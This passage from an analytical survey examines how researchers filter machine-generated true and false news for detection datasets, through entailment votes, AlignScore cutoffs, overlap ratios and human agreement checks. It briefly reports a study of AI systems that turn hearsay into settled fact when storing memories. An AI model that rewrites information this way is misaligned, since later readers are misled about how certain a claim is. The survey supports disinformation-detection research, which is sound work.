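The answer check sorts the first five versions correctly with the question about Sundays, but gets three wrong with the question about desks. In the question-answer method, the model also changes whatever its question is about, so the check can confirm that a planned change is still in the article, but not that the change was worth making. The general filter works without a plan and can detect a change anywhere in the article, but it treats all changes alike.

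Both checks accepted articles that changed only details. Human raters scored a sample of the accepted articles on a scale from 0 (only details changed) to 1 (the theme changed). The average score was 0.438 for the detail-level method, 0.677 for the broader question-answer method and 0.844 for VLPrompt.

Another weakness of the answer check is that the same model generates the article and checks it. The check takes place in the same reply, at temperature 0.7, a few steps after the model has written the planned false answer, so the model could repeat that answer without finding it in the new article. A separate request containing only the question and the generated article would prevent this.

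### What the judge's reasons revealed

Sun and colleagues counted the words in GPT-3.5's explanations to see how the generated articles differed from their sources. The phrases "doesn't mention", "raise concern" and "different perspective" stood out. Words about themes and perspectives were most typical of the summary method, while words such as "specific" and "detail" were most typical of the question-answer methods. Both kinds of words were common for VLPrompt.

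The first phrase suggests that the judge often cited omissions. Sun and colleagues interpret it as showing that the models dropped or modified details. The difference between dropping and modifying matters for a filter because a shortened library report that leaves out the desks contains nothing false, yet the judge could correctly answer "yes" because the report doesn't mention them. Word counts can't show how many articles passed for this reason alone. A researcher would have to read each explanation and set aside those that cite only an omission. Even then, an explanation doesn't prove what determined the judge's answer.

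### Asking about one fact at a time

Some later filters ask about particular facts instead of whole articles. Golob and Sittar (2024), in *Fact Manipulation in News*, had a model extract up to seven kinds of fact, such as the place and date of an event, from true reports on the Syrian war. The model then changed some of these facts and rewrote the reports. Afterwards, a judge decided whether each fact "really corresponded" to the article's content.

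The results depended on how the judge interpreted that phrase. A judge that requires the same words treats a paraphrase as a change of fact. Golob and Sittar preferred a comparison of meaning, but this sometimes led the judge to treat an old name and its replacement as the same group and miss a real change. In long reports covering several events, the model often changed a name in only some of the events, and the judge could still find the original.

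Trivial alterations remained a problem. In one case, the model changed casualties of unknown status to civilians, although the report had already implied they were civilians. Golob and Sittar comment that such an article "is not really fake".

Golob and Sittar's tests also show that a generator's failures can look like a judge's errors. They gave the judge true reports and altered versions, which it labelled by comparing them with the extracted facts. In the better of two test sets, precision was 0.70 and recall 0.80. Their discussion implies that these figures treat "true" as the positive label, so 30% of the reports that the judge labelled true were supposed to be false. When they looked into the low precision, they found that some of the altered versions had not changed at all, so the judge was right to label them true. They then added the check to their production process. More than 90%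 of the new facts made it into the final articles, though some appeared only as extra sentences that hardly affected the main topic.

Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, split the check into two measures. Dissimilarity is the number of selected facts whose meaning differs after the change, and correctness is the number of changed facts that match the rewritten article. They used both to describe their dataset of COVID-19 news and tweets, not to decide which items to keep.

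Most items scored well on dissimilarity. Those without a perfect score usually still contained a changed fact, but the judge rated the change as too small. A filter that required a perfect score would therefore reject real falsifications. The VLPrompt request has the opposite risk, because it accepts any difference. Correctness was lower because the generating model often failed to carry out every step.

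An article can also contain both the old fact and the new one. In one example from Sittar and colleagues, a health warning from the source remained and the final paragraph contradicted it. Asking only whether the new claim is present would miss this problem, so a filter also needs to ask whether the original claim is gone. If the library report announces Sunday closing in its first paragraph and Sunday opening in its last, the answer to the first question favours keeping the article and the answer to the second favours rejecting it.

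### Asking whether the facts are the same

Researchers who test whether detectors rely on writing style need rewrites that keep the facts unchanged, so they ask a judge model nearly the same question a disinformation filter would, but want the opposite answer. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) changed the emotional tone of articles, then asked Llama 3.1 whether both versions presented the same factual information regardless of sentiment. *MANTIS* (2026) covers changes of style, emotion and framing, and its judge checks whether the two articles share "the same factual information and core factual claim".

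Both judges ran on small samples, of 30 and 60 pairs, to check whether their answers matched human labels, and neither filtered a whole dataset. Either question could still serve as a disinformation filter if articles that got a "no" were kept. A copy or paraphrase would get a "yes" and be rejected, with no conflicting reply rule to let the paraphrase through.

The two questions differ in how they handle minor facts. Changing 42 desks to 43 alters the factual information, so the judge in Tahmasebi and colleagues' test would answer "no" and the article would pass the reversed filter. The question in *MANTIS* combines two conditions. If the judge reads it literally, the desk change fails the first condition and the answer is also "no", but a judge that concentrates on the core claim would answer "yes". Asking only about the core claim would reject the desk change more reliably. It would also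 reject articles that falsify an important but secondary fact, such as who will pay for Sunday opening.

Quotations are another kind of secondary fact. When Tahmasebi and colleagues had an expert compare rewrites with their originals, most of the failures among the negative versions came from altered quotes. A filter that asks about the core claim could easily miss such changes.

*MANTIS* also keeps models from judging their own rewrites. GPT-5-mini rewrote the English articles and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them, and the two swapped roles for the Chinese articles. This removes the shortcut in the question-answer check, where the judge had already seen the planned answer.

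A judge model may focus on the core claim even when the question is about something else. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies AI systems that turn hearsay into fact when they rewrite information and store it as memories. A judge was given each source with its rewrite and asked whether the stored version would mislead a later reader. On real system output, it missed 14 of the 20 cases a human had flagged, although nearly all of its own flags were correct. Its explanations for the misses included the comment that the memory "accurately captures the core fact".

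The same tendency would cause false rejections in a disinformation filter. Suppose the source says that, according to one councillor, the library may close on Sundays, and the generated article reports the closure as settled. The article keeps the topic and the central event but drops the uncertainty. A judge that checks only the central event would reject it as a paraphrase.

A larger model narrowed the gap in *FACTWASH* but did not close it. The test used only two models and one wording of the question, so a different question might work better. Requiring the judge to quote the passages that support its verdict might also help. A researcher could then check whether those passages really differ, which is quicker than comparing two full articles. In this test, the judge quoted the source for 89 of 90 items without being required to.

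### Questions that leave out the source

Other filters use a question about the generated article alone. Wang and colleagues based the MANYFAKE filter on a sample of 480 articles, in which two researchers had flagged 7 refusals, 7 fiction notices, 17 corrections and 18 articles that they could not confirm as true or false. Of the 449 articles left after removing the first three groups, 431 (96%) had no flag, which matches the pass rate that Wang and colleagues report after filtering.

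That pass rate is weak evidence about copying, because the filter did not check for it. This may matter less for MANYFAKE than for a dataset of rewritten articles, since most of MANYFAKE's generation methods start from a claim and some background instead of a complete news report.

Kanaan and colleagues asked their judge to rate, as an average online reader, how believable a text would seem and to say whether people would be likely to share it. The judge rejected texts mostly because it considered them unlikely to be shared. Acceptance rates by topic ranged from 26% for education to 97% for health. Neither question concerns accuracy, which helps explain why so many true statements were accepted.

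The same judge rejected texts that the researchers needed. For a later experiment, Kanaan and colleagues generated 980 notices addressed to readers. The judge accepted 77% to 88% of those about practical arrangements such as schedules, but none of the 400 about consumer finance and one of the 400 about disaster relief. The researchers kept both topics in the study under a rule they had set before testing any models. The judge's answers may have been accurate, since many of the payment notices resembled familiar scams. But a text can be false even if few people would believe it, and filtering by believability would have removed almost every example from these two topics.

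## Filters that use scores and thresholds: what they accept and reject

Other filters score each generated article and keep it if the score falls on the right side of a cutoff. A cutoff is easy to apply to tens of thousands of texts, but someone has to choose it, and a score for a whole article can hide what happened in a single sentence.

### Scoring only the sentence that changed

Huang and McKeown avoided the problem with comparing whole articles when they built PropaNews, their dataset of 2,256 true and false articles. A summarization model picked the most important sentence in each true report, and a second model wrote a replacement for it. The filter then compared the replacement only with the original sentence.

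The same comparison guided the training of the model that wrote the replacements. Its reward, as described earlier, was −P(y* → y′), where P(y* → y′) is the probability that the original sentence y* entails the replacement y′. For each gap, the model produced two replacements: y′, with some randomness in the choice of words, and y″, with the most probable word at every step. Training depended on the difference between their rewards:

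r(y′) − r(y″) = P(y* → y″) − P(y* → y′)

Suppose y* reports that the Harrow Bay council voted to keep the library open on Sundays. If y″ says that councillors backed Sunday opening, its entailment probability might be 0.90. If y′ says that they rejected it, the probability might be 0.05. The difference of 0.85 is positive, so training makes y′ more likely. A negative difference would make y′ less likely.

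This penalty had a weight of only 0.01. The main training objective had a weight of 1 and rewarded the model for predicting the original sentence, which pushes it towards the truth. Even so, the penalty reduced entailed replacements from 7.8% to 3.2%, as reported earlier. Both figures only approximate the share of paraphrases, because the NLI model was wrong on 9.8% of pairs in a standard test, about three times the 3.2% it flagged here.

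The PropaNews filter rejects a verbatim repeat, since a sentence entails itself, and accepts a one-word change that reverses the meaning. It can also accept a true sentence taken from elsewhere in the report. For example, a replacement stating that the library has 42 study desks passes because the sentence about the vote does not entail it, even though the same fact appears further down in the report. The filter also ran before the last stage of generation, in which Huang and McKeown added an invented quotation from an authority to 30% of the false articles and emotive wording to another 30%.

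### PURIFY's vote and cutoffs

Lucas and colleagues built a filter called PURIFY for F3, their dataset of machine-written true and false news. It applies one rule to the true news and another to the false.

In the first stage, three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM-2 and LLaMA-2) vote on entailment. The filter keeps a true text if the majority finds entailment and a false text if the majority finds none. Voting helps when the models make different mistakes. If each were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be wrong about 10% of the time. But Lucas and colleagues report that all the models sometimes struggled with the more nuanced pairs, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the models share. One of the three models, GPT-3.5, had also generated the texts.

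The direction of the test also matters. The appendix defines it as whether the generated text entails the original, and even an accurate summary fails that test. Lucas and colleagues made some of their true texts by summarizing, so the rule, applied strictly, would reject many of them but keep the same summaries if they were among the false texts.

The second stage uses AlignScore, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well one text supports another. PURIFY keeps a false text if it scores at most 0.36 and a true text if it scores at least 0.61. It discards a text that scores 0.5, whatever its label.

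| Stage | Texts removed | Texts left | Removed, as a share of texts entering the stage | Removed, as a share of all generated texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 43,272 | – | – |
| Entailment vote | 3,617 | 39,655 | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| AlignScore | 11,988 | 27,667 | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Both | 15,605 | 27,667 | – | 36.1% |

Lucas and colleagues report that 38% of the generated texts were misaligned with their instructions. They added 8% and 30%, but the 30% is a share of only the texts that passed the vote. As a share of all the generated texts, the total is 36%.

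That total also doesn't give the failure rate for false articles. AlignScore removed 3,281 false texts and 8,707 true ones. The final dataset has 16,915 false and 10,752 true texts, so 20,196 false and 19,459 true texts must have entered the AlignScore stage. It therefore rejected 16% of the false texts and 45% of the true ones.

The losses were very uneven between sources. For reports about COVID-19, the finished dataset has 6,289 true articles and 5,667 false ones. For political articles from FakeNewsNet, it has 681 true and 5,703 false, although the true and false articles started from the same true reports. These counts could mean either that GPT-3.5 paraphrased political news badly or that the filter wrongly rejected good paraphrases of it.

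### How an average hides a false sentence

AlignScore can give a high score to an article that contains a serious falsehood, because of how it combines sentences. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes the procedure. The program splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the generated text into sentences. It scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score, and averages the results:

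AlignScore = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ a(cⱼ, sᵢ)

Here n is the number of sentences in the generated text, and a(cⱼ, sᵢ) is the model's probability that chunk cⱼ supports sentence sᵢ. *Adapting AlignScore Mertic for Factual Consistency Evaluation of Text in Russian* (2025) describes a Russian version that follows the same steps with overlapping chunks.

Suppose a generated article has 20 sentences. The source supports 19 of them, which score 0.98 each, and the other one reverses the council's decision and scores 0.02. The average is

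(19 × 0.98 + 0.02) ÷ 20 = 0.93

PURIFY would discard this article from the false half because its average score, 0.93, is far above 0.36. If true and false sentences kept the same scores, 13 of the 20 sentences would have to be false for the average to fall to 0.36. In the true half, a paraphrase with seven false sentences would average 0.64 and stay in the dataset as real news.

PURIFY therefore tends to reject articles in which only one or two claims are false, the kind that Huang and McKeown found most often in their sample of human-written disinformation. This also works against one of F3's aims. A third of its settings for generating false news specified subtle changes, and the articles that best match that instruction are the most likely to score too high.

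Whether a text passes depends partly on its length. In a one-sentence social media post, the average is the score of that sentence, so a one-word reversal scores 0.02 and passes. In a two-sentence post with one false sentence, the average is 0.50, which is too high to be accepted as false and too low to be accepted as true. About a third of the false texts in F3 (5,382 of 16,915) are posts, so texts in different parts of the dataset needed quite different amounts of falsehood to pass the same cutoff.

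Taking each sentence's highest score causes a problem in long reports. Suppose the source describes this year's vote to keep Sunday opening and, many paragraphs later, a vote ten years ago to end it. The sentence "The council voted to end Sunday opening" could score high against the chunk about the older vote. The program would keep that score and ignore the chunk about this year's vote, which contradicts the sentence.

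Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would catch the single false sentence among 20, but errors would again add up over a long article.

### Where the cutoffs came from

Lucas and colleagues calculated both cutoffs from the scores of the generated texts. For false texts, the formula was

cutoff = (Q₉₀ + IQR + σ) ÷ 2

Q₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the false texts' scores, IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and σ is the standard deviation. For true texts, the formula uses the true texts' scores and subtracts σ instead of adding it.

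Neither formula uses human labels. The cutoffs mark positions in a distribution, and the calculation does not test whether texts below 0.36 are false or texts above 0.61 are faithful.

A cutoff calculated this way also becomes more lenient as the generator gets worse. Suppose 95% of the texts requested as false have scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.3, and the other 5% are copies scoring 0.98. The formula gives a cutoff of 0.32. If the generator gets worse and 20% of its outputs are copies, the 90th percentile rises to 0.98 and the cutoff to 0.75. The copies would still fail, but a text scoring 0.7 would now pass as false, even though the source supports most of its sentences.

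The formula for true texts has a different weakness, because it calculates a minimum score starting from the 90th percentile, near the top of the group's scores. A low percentile would be a more natural starting point for a minimum. Using the 90th may help explain why the filter removed nearly half of the true texts.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) uses a much lower AlignScore cutoff than F3 does. Its system answers questions from retrieved documents and replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the answer scores below 0.1. Earlier work had found this value to be the best for a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles. A text that scores 0.3 would count as sufficiently supported in this system but as a successful falsification in F3. The two filters have different purposes, so their cutoffs need not match, but the score alone clearly does not determine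 whether a text is supported or false.

### Embedding distances in F3

After these two stages, Lucas and colleagues measured the embedding distance between each remaining text and its source, where 0 means no difference. They used the distance to check that the texts had stayed on topic, and removed no texts because of it.

Distances ranged from 0.001 to 0.014 for false texts and from 0 to 0.010 for true ones, so a text with a distance from 0.001 to 0.010 could belong to either class. A filter that kept only texts above 0.010 as false would admit no true texts but would lose every false text at or below that value. Keeping everything from 0.001 upwards would retain all the false texts but also admit true texts from nearly their whole range.

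The two ranges give only the extremes, not how many texts lie in the overlap, but Lucas and colleagues describe the patterns for the two classes as largely indistinct. The result is more informative because the texts had already passed the vote and the AlignScore cutoffs. Even after those stages had removed every text with a middling AlignScore, embedding distance did not separate the two classes.

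### More scores in BLUFF

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) extends PURIFY to news in dozens of languages. Its filter, mPURIFY, combines automatic scores, including AlignScore and several measures of edit distance, with ratings from model judges. The cutoffs again differ between true and false articles. A true article needs ratings of at least 4 for factual, logical, semantic and contextual consistency with its source. A false article must meet all four of its limits: at most 3 for factual, semantic and contextual consistency, and at most 4 for logical consistency.

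A verbatim copy should get top ratings for consistency and so fail the filter for false articles. The outcome for a one-word reversal is less certain. Reversing the library vote changes a central fact but not the context. If a judge gives the reversed article a 5 for contextual consistency, the article fails, however low its factual rating. In BLUFF, 94.1% of the false articles passed the combined consistency check, so either most of the changes were large or the judges lowered all their ratings once they noticed a false fact.

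The filter has two safeguards that PURIFY lacks. A judge directly rates how heavily an article manipulates its source, and a false article needs a rating of at least 2 to pass. The generating model also keeps a log of its changes, and a judge checks that they appear in the article. Like the answer check in the question-answer method, the log check does not measure whether a change matters.

The overall yield is of little use for judging any of these comparisons. The researchers generated 181,966 samples and removed 52% of them for defects such as incomplete output, broken formatting and severe mistranslation, leaving 87,211. The consistency ratings and other cutoffs then removed another 8,768, or 10% of the remainder, leaving 78,443. The yield also varied widely between generating models. The filter kept 86% to 87% of the output from versions of GPT-4.1 but only 0.2% from Llama 4 Scout.

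Lucas and colleagues give retention rates of 23.0% for true news and 20.1% for false news, both calculated as shares of all 181,966 samples rather than of each class. If half of the samples were meant to be true and half false, the acceptance rates within each class would be about 46% and 40%.

### A permitted range of overlap

BharatGather uses a much simpler rule, which requires a sequence-matching ratio of 0.65 to 0.92 for false texts and 0.60 to 0.90 for true ones.

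The upper limit of 0.92 rejects both verbatim repeats and small falsifications. If the program compares words and the model replaces them one for one, the ratio for a 200-word article is 1 − k ÷ 200, where k is the number of replaced words. A false text of that length therefore needs between 16 and 70 replaced words to pass. A one-word reversal scores 0.995 and fails, and it could pass only in a text of 12 words or fewer.

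Bramhecha and colleagues asked for two or three subtle distortions, but a model that makes them by changing only five or six words fails the filter's check. To pass, it also has to reword parts of the article unrelated to the falsehood.

Nor do the changes have to be false. Any of these versions of a true 200-word report would pass as a false text:

- a light paraphrase that replaces 30 words with synonyms (ratio 0.85)
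- a complete copy with 35 words of accurate background added at the end (0.92)
- a copy that stops 30 words early (0.92)

The ranges for true and false texts are almost the same. A text with a ratio of 0.80 is acceptable under either label, so passing the filter gives no evidence about which label is correct.

How much this matters depends on what the model was rewriting, which Bramhecha and colleagues describe in two ways. In describing the generation step, they say that the model distorts a verified article. In that case, a paraphrase is true and the label "false" is wrong. In describing the training data, they say that the model reworded a viral claim that fact-checkers had already examined and that carried the label "false". A faithful paraphrase of that claim would also be false, so the label would be right and an overlap range would be a sensible way to ensure variety.

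The three retries allowed for each text make the filter look more lenient than it is. The researchers started from 2,368 records and planned two texts for each, or 4,736 in total. The dataset contains 3,595, which is 76%. Suppose that the missing texts are those that failed all four attempts, and that each attempt has the same independent chance p of passing. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.76

which gives a p of about 0.30. An acceptance rate of 76% per requested text could thus come from a filter that rejects 70% of individual attempts.

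### A minimum overlap and a judge that must be wrong

*MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 646 pairs of short medical answers. Each pair has a true answer and one with a small factual error, and the two are meant to differ as little as possible. GPT-4o first rewrote each human-written answer in its own style, so that a detector could not use authorship as a clue, and then introduced the error.

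The filter first discards a false answer if its ROUGE-L recall against the true one is below 0.7. It then shows a model judge both answers and asks which is correct. If the judge picks the true answer, the filter discards the false one as too easy to detect. The process repeats until a false answer passes both steps.

Small edits pass the overlap step. Changing one word in the 15-word first sentence of the library report gives a recall of 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93. A full reversal in new words fails because it shares too little wording with the original. BharatGather's rule does roughly the opposite, rejecting the smallest edits and accepting moderate rewording.

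Neither step explicitly rejects an identical text. A copy has a recall of 1, so it passes the overlap step. The judge then has to choose between two identical answers with no basis for preferring either. If it picks at random, the filter accepts the copy half the time. Because the process repeats after each rejection, a model that keeps returning the same copy would have a 94% chance of getting it accepted within four attempts.

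Kwok and colleagues describe their rule in two ways that treat ties differently. In their text, they keep an answer only if the judge wrongly prefers it, but their algorithm discards an answer only if the judge prefers the true one. If the judge rates a copy and the true answer as equally good, the rule in the text rejects the copy and the algorithm keeps it. Comparing the two strings before calling the judge would solve the problem with almost no extra computation.

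The order of the answers can also decide the verdict. Kwok and colleagues tested several other judges by swapping the two answers. One picked the first answer 97% of the time, and two stronger ones gave the same verdict in both orders only 51% to 54% of the time. Kwok and colleagues therefore counted a pair as solved in that later test only if the judge was right in both orders. If the filter had the same requirement, a judge that always picked the first answer could no longer get a copy accepted.

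Selecting for the judge's mistakes also raises the share of answers that are not false. Suppose 100 candidates pass the overlap step, of which 90 contain a real error and 10 are harmless rewordings. The judge finds the error in 70% of the 90, so the filter keeps the other 27. For the harmless rewordings, both answers are correct, and if the judge guesses, the filter keeps 5. The share of harmless rewordings rises from 10% to 16% (5 of 32). In this design, a more accurate judge makes the benchmark harder but raises that share further. If the judge finds 90% of the errors, the filter keeps 9 real errors and the same 5 rewordings, and the share rises to 36%.

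Only 85% of the 646 published pairs reach the overlap target of 0.7. Under the stated rule, the filter should have discarded the other 97 or so. Kwok and colleagues attribute the lower average overlap to false answers with an added clause. But added words cannot lower recall, which measures only how much of the true answer appears in the false one. Added words do lower the versions of ROUGE-L that also count precision, so the published figures may come from a different version of the score than the one in the filter.

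*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) also sets a minimum similarity but no maximum. Its filter discards a generated false text if its meaning is too far from the query it was written for. A minimum similarity removes off-topic texts, but not true texts on the same topic. The benchmark also uses an NLI model, but to check that the correct evidence supports the correct claim.

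### A copy and a one-word reversal under each rule

The table compares the rules for keeping a false text. It assumes that the NLI models and AlignScore make no reading mistakes.

| Dataset | Rule for a false text | Verbatim repeat | One-word reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropaNews | The original sentence does not entail its replacement | Rejected | Kept |
| F3 | The majority finds no entailment, and AlignScore is at most 0.36 | Rejected | Rejected in a long article, kept in a one-sentence post |
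| BLUFF | Ratings for consistency with the source are low, and other checks pass | Rejected | Depends on the ratings for meaning and context |
| BharatGather | The sequence-matching ratio is between 0.65 and 0.92 | Rejected | Rejected, except in texts of 12 words or fewer |
| MedFabric | ROUGE-L recall is at least 0.7, and the judge prefers the false answer | Kept about half the time if the judge has to guess | Kept only if the judge misses the error |

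PropaNews is the only one of the five whose rule handles both cases correctly at any length, because the changed sentence is already identified. A filter for whole articles could recover some of that advantage by first setting aside identical sentences. In a one-word reversal of a 20-sentence article, that would leave a single pair of sentences for the entailment test, so averaging would not dilute the result. But in a full rewrite no sentences are identical, so the program would have to match corresponding sentences before comparing them.

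## How far the filters agree with human judges

To find out how often a filter is right, people have to read and judge some of the articles themselves, ideally both accepted and rejected ones. Sun and colleagues checked both kinds for VLPrompt.

### The check on VLPrompt

Sun and colleagues drew 80 articles at random from their dataset and another 80 from the articles that GPT-3.5 had rejected. Each group contained ten articles from each of the eight generation methods. Two people did the same task as the filter, comparing each article with its source. They confirmed all 80 acceptances and 57 of the 80 rejections. The other 23 rejected articles confused them because these differed from their sources, but only slightly. Sun and colleagues conclude that the filter is generally reliable.

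Finding no errors in 80 accepted articles is a good result, but it does not mean that the error rate is zero. If a share x of the kept articles were failures, the chance of drawing 80 without a single failure would be (1 − x)⁸⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 0.037

Up to 3.7% of the kept articles could therefore be false acceptances, or about 50 of the 1,345 generated articles in the dataset. The sample contains only ten kept articles per method, so the same calculation gives an upper bound of 26% for any one method. If one in ten of a method's kept articles were a copy, a sample of ten would still contain no copies about 35% of the time.

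Both bounds apply to the share of kept articles that are failures, not to the false-acceptance rate.

It is also unclear whether the bounds describe the filter alone, because people may have removed copies before the sample was drawn. Sun and colleagues took the accepted sample from their dataset, assembled "following both automatic and manual evaluations". They also mention reviewing the generated articles and excluding those that merely repeated their sources. If that review came before the draw, the 80 articles tested the filter and the human review together. A filter that let through ten copies in every hundred articles would then look perfect if the reviewers had caught the copies.

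Sun and colleagues don't report how often the two human judges agreed, or whether the judges knew the filter's verdicts. A judge who knows that an article passed may look less hard for reasons to reject it.

### Good articles among the rejections

The 23 borderline articles make up 28.75% of the rejected sample. If they were all good enough to keep, the filter's recall for a method with success rate s would be

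recall = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × 0.2875)

The first term in the denominator is the share of attempts that produced an article the filter kept, and the second is the share that produced a good article the filter rejected. The result is 0.647 ÷ (0.647 + 0.353 × 0.2875) = 0.86 for VLPrompt and 0.084 ÷ (0.084 + 0.916 × 0.2875) = 0.24 for the detail-level question-answer method.

| Method | Kept articles per 100 attempts | Good articles rejected per 100 attempts | Recall |
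|---|---|---|---|
| VLPrompt | 64.7 | 10.1 | 86% |
| Summary | 58.0 | 12.1 | 83% |
| Question-answer | 12.6 | 25.1 | 33% |
| Longer VLPrompt, Vicuna | 11.8 | 25.4 | 32% |
| Question-answer, about a detail | 8.4 | 26.3 | 24% |

The same share of wrong rejections lowers recall far more for a method whose articles the filter often rejects. Calculating recall directly from the sample would hide this difference. The sample contains 80 good articles that the filter kept and 23 that it rejected, so recall would be 80 ÷ 103, or 78%, for every method. That figure would be right only if the filter had accepted half of each method's output.

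The table depends on four assumptions. The first two are that all 23 borderline articles were good and that all the kept articles were good. The third is that the 23 were spread evenly over the eight methods, at about three in ten for each. The fourth, which applies only to the two question-answer methods, is that the articles the separate answer check dropped were good as often as those the general filter rejected.

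The even spread is the least plausible of these assumptions, because a method that changes details would produce small differences. Recall for the detail-level method would be 13% if six of its ten rejected articles were good, and 100% if none were. Ten articles are too few to narrow this range much. Even if three of the ten were good, the 95% interval for the true share of good articles among those rejected would run from 7% to 65%, and recall could be anywhere from 12% to 58%.

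### "Different" and "theme changed" are separate standards

The two evaluators said the borderline articles might be "qualified for differences but unqualified as a theme-changer". The assessment of the filter depends on which of these two standards applies.

A library report that changes 42 study desks to 43 meets the first standard but fails the second. The same is true of one that falsifies a more important secondary fact, such as who will pay for the library to open on Sundays.

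The human ratings of how much each article had changed show that many accepted articles also fall short of the stricter standard. Raters could give 0 if only details had changed, 0.5 if part of the theme had changed, and 1 if the whole theme had changed. Sun and colleagues report an average of 0.469 for the articles that Vicuna generated, close to the 0.438 for the detail-level question-answer method. If the raters used only those three scores, an average of 0.438 means that at most 44% of the ratings were 1 and at least 12% were 0.

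| Group in the check | If any change of fact is enough | If the theme must change |
|---|---|---|
| 80 accepted articles | All correct | Probably some false acceptances |
| 57 confirmed rejections | Correct | Correct |
| 23 borderline rejections | False rejections | Correct |

The claim that the filters are reliable depends on judging acceptances by the lenient standard (left-hand column) and rejections by the strict one (right-hand column). If the lenient standard is used for both, a filter makes few false acceptances but rejects many usable articles from some methods. Under the strict standard, those rejections are correct, but some of the articles in the dataset shouldn't be there.

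Neither standard requires an article to be false, so the evaluators could confirm one that differed from its source only by leaving something out.

### Checks that ask about truth

About 400 crowdsourcing workers checked PropaNews for Huang and McKeown, completing roughly 2,000 tasks. They looked for outside evidence and could catch a true sentence that the entailment filter had let through. But they checked only what the filter had kept, so their verdicts don't measure its false rejections.

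The two researchers who checked MANYFAKE could also consult fact-checking sources. Each read 480 articles, 80 from each of six generation strategies, and followed written criteria for each strategy. Wang and colleagues report that the two researchers agreed on 93.5% of the articles and flagged 49 in total, of the four kinds described earlier.

The 96% pass rate after cleaning matches a recount of the same 480 articles, so it doesn't appear to come from a second check. The recount assumes that the cleaning filter would catch all 31 of the refusals, fiction notices and corrections it was designed around and discard no other articles. A fresh sample would show how well the filter handles articles that weren't used to design it.

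The researchers also read the articles after the first stage of generation. Other models then revised the texts, in some cases several times, to add invented authorities, extra background or true facts. A revision could remove a falsehood or introduce a disclaimer, and the 96% figure doesn't reflect such changes.

*Can Large Language Models Detect Misinformation in Scientific News Reporting?* describes a manual check of supposedly true articles in SciNews, a dataset of scientific news about COVID-19. A language model had written these articles by summarizing research abstracts in the style of a newspaper, and some of the summaries were invalid. The team read two samples of 50 and compared their findings with ROUGE-2, an overlap score based on pairs of consecutive words. Of the summaries that scored above 0.4, 2% were invalid, compared with 30% of those that scored 0.4 or below. The team therefore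 kept only summaries that scored above 0.4.

If each sample came from one side of the cutoff, the percentages correspond to 1 and 15 invalid summaries out of 50. One in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The other 35 low-scoring summaries were valid, so 70% of the rejections in that sample were mistakes. If half of all the summaries had scored above 0.4, the filter would have kept only 58% of the valid ones:

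0.5 × 0.98 ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

This filter favours the texts closest to their sources, while the false half of a dataset needs texts that differ from them. An exact copy of an abstract would score 1 and pass. It would be labelled correctly, but a detector trained on near-copies would not learn how much a faithful report can differ from the research it describes.

The SciNews reviewers also judged validity quite forgivingly. Some true summaries cited journals that don't exist or quoted invented scientists, but the team counted a summary as invalid only when the fabrication altered its overall validity. Under VLPrompt's lenient standard, an invented quotation would be enough for an article to count as different, so a reviewer applying that standard to SciNews would have found more invalid summaries.

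### Why high agreement can mean little

If two people check 100 articles and each flags five as failures, with no overlap, their raw agreement is still 90% because they agree on the 90 articles that neither flagged.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each person gives each verdict. Here each person gives one verdict 95% of the time and the other 5%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Their actual agreement is 0.90, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = −0.05.

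For MANYFAKE, the two researchers agreed 93.5% of the time, but about 90% of the articles had no flag, which makes chance agreement likely. If each researcher flagged about 10% of the articles, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, would be about 0.65. That is respectable, but much less impressive than the raw percentage.

The difference is even clearer in a test of GPT-4 as a substitute for human raters. Vykopal and colleagues had people and GPT-4 sort 840 generated texts into refusals, articles with a disclaimer and articles with neither. Kappa was 0.82 between the human raters but only 0.45 between GPT-4 and the human verdicts. Given the totals in each category, a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to about 89% raw agreement.

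People put 779 of those 840 texts in the "neither" category. A program that labeled every text "neither" would therefore have matched them on 93% of the texts. Its raw agreement would be higher than GPT-4's, but it would have found no refusals or disclaimers, and its kappa would be zero.

GPT-4 erred mostly by flagging too many texts. It marked 116 as refusals or disclaimers, compared with 61 for the human raters, so at least 55 of the 116 were false alarms. It also confused the two categories. For the Falcon model, the raters found 35 refusals and 11 disclaimers, whereas GPT-4 found 17 and 52. As a filter, GPT-4 would have discarded at least 7% of the texts in which the raters found neither.

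Agreement between two automated checks can also vary widely depending on what they look for. In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation*, a search for stock phrases and a model judge agreed on 97% of texts when looking for refusals, with a kappa of 0.89. When looking for stray code and other formatting debris, they agreed on 84%, but kappa fell to 0.24. Neither figure measures agreement with people, and two programs can agree because they make the same mistake. Five human annotators rated 109 texts for the same study, but they judged how well each one suited its intended audience.

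When failures are rare, one or two articles can change kappa greatly. Suppose two people each flag one of the same 100 articles. Kappa is 1 if they flag the same article and −0.01 if they flag different ones, although they still agree on the other 98.

Huang and McKeown expected nearly all of their generated sentences to be inaccurate, so they used Worker Agreement With Aggregate instead of kappa. This measure compares each worker's answers with the majority's. It gave a precision of 80.0%, a recall of 78.9% and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 79.5%, which they describe as moderate to high agreement.

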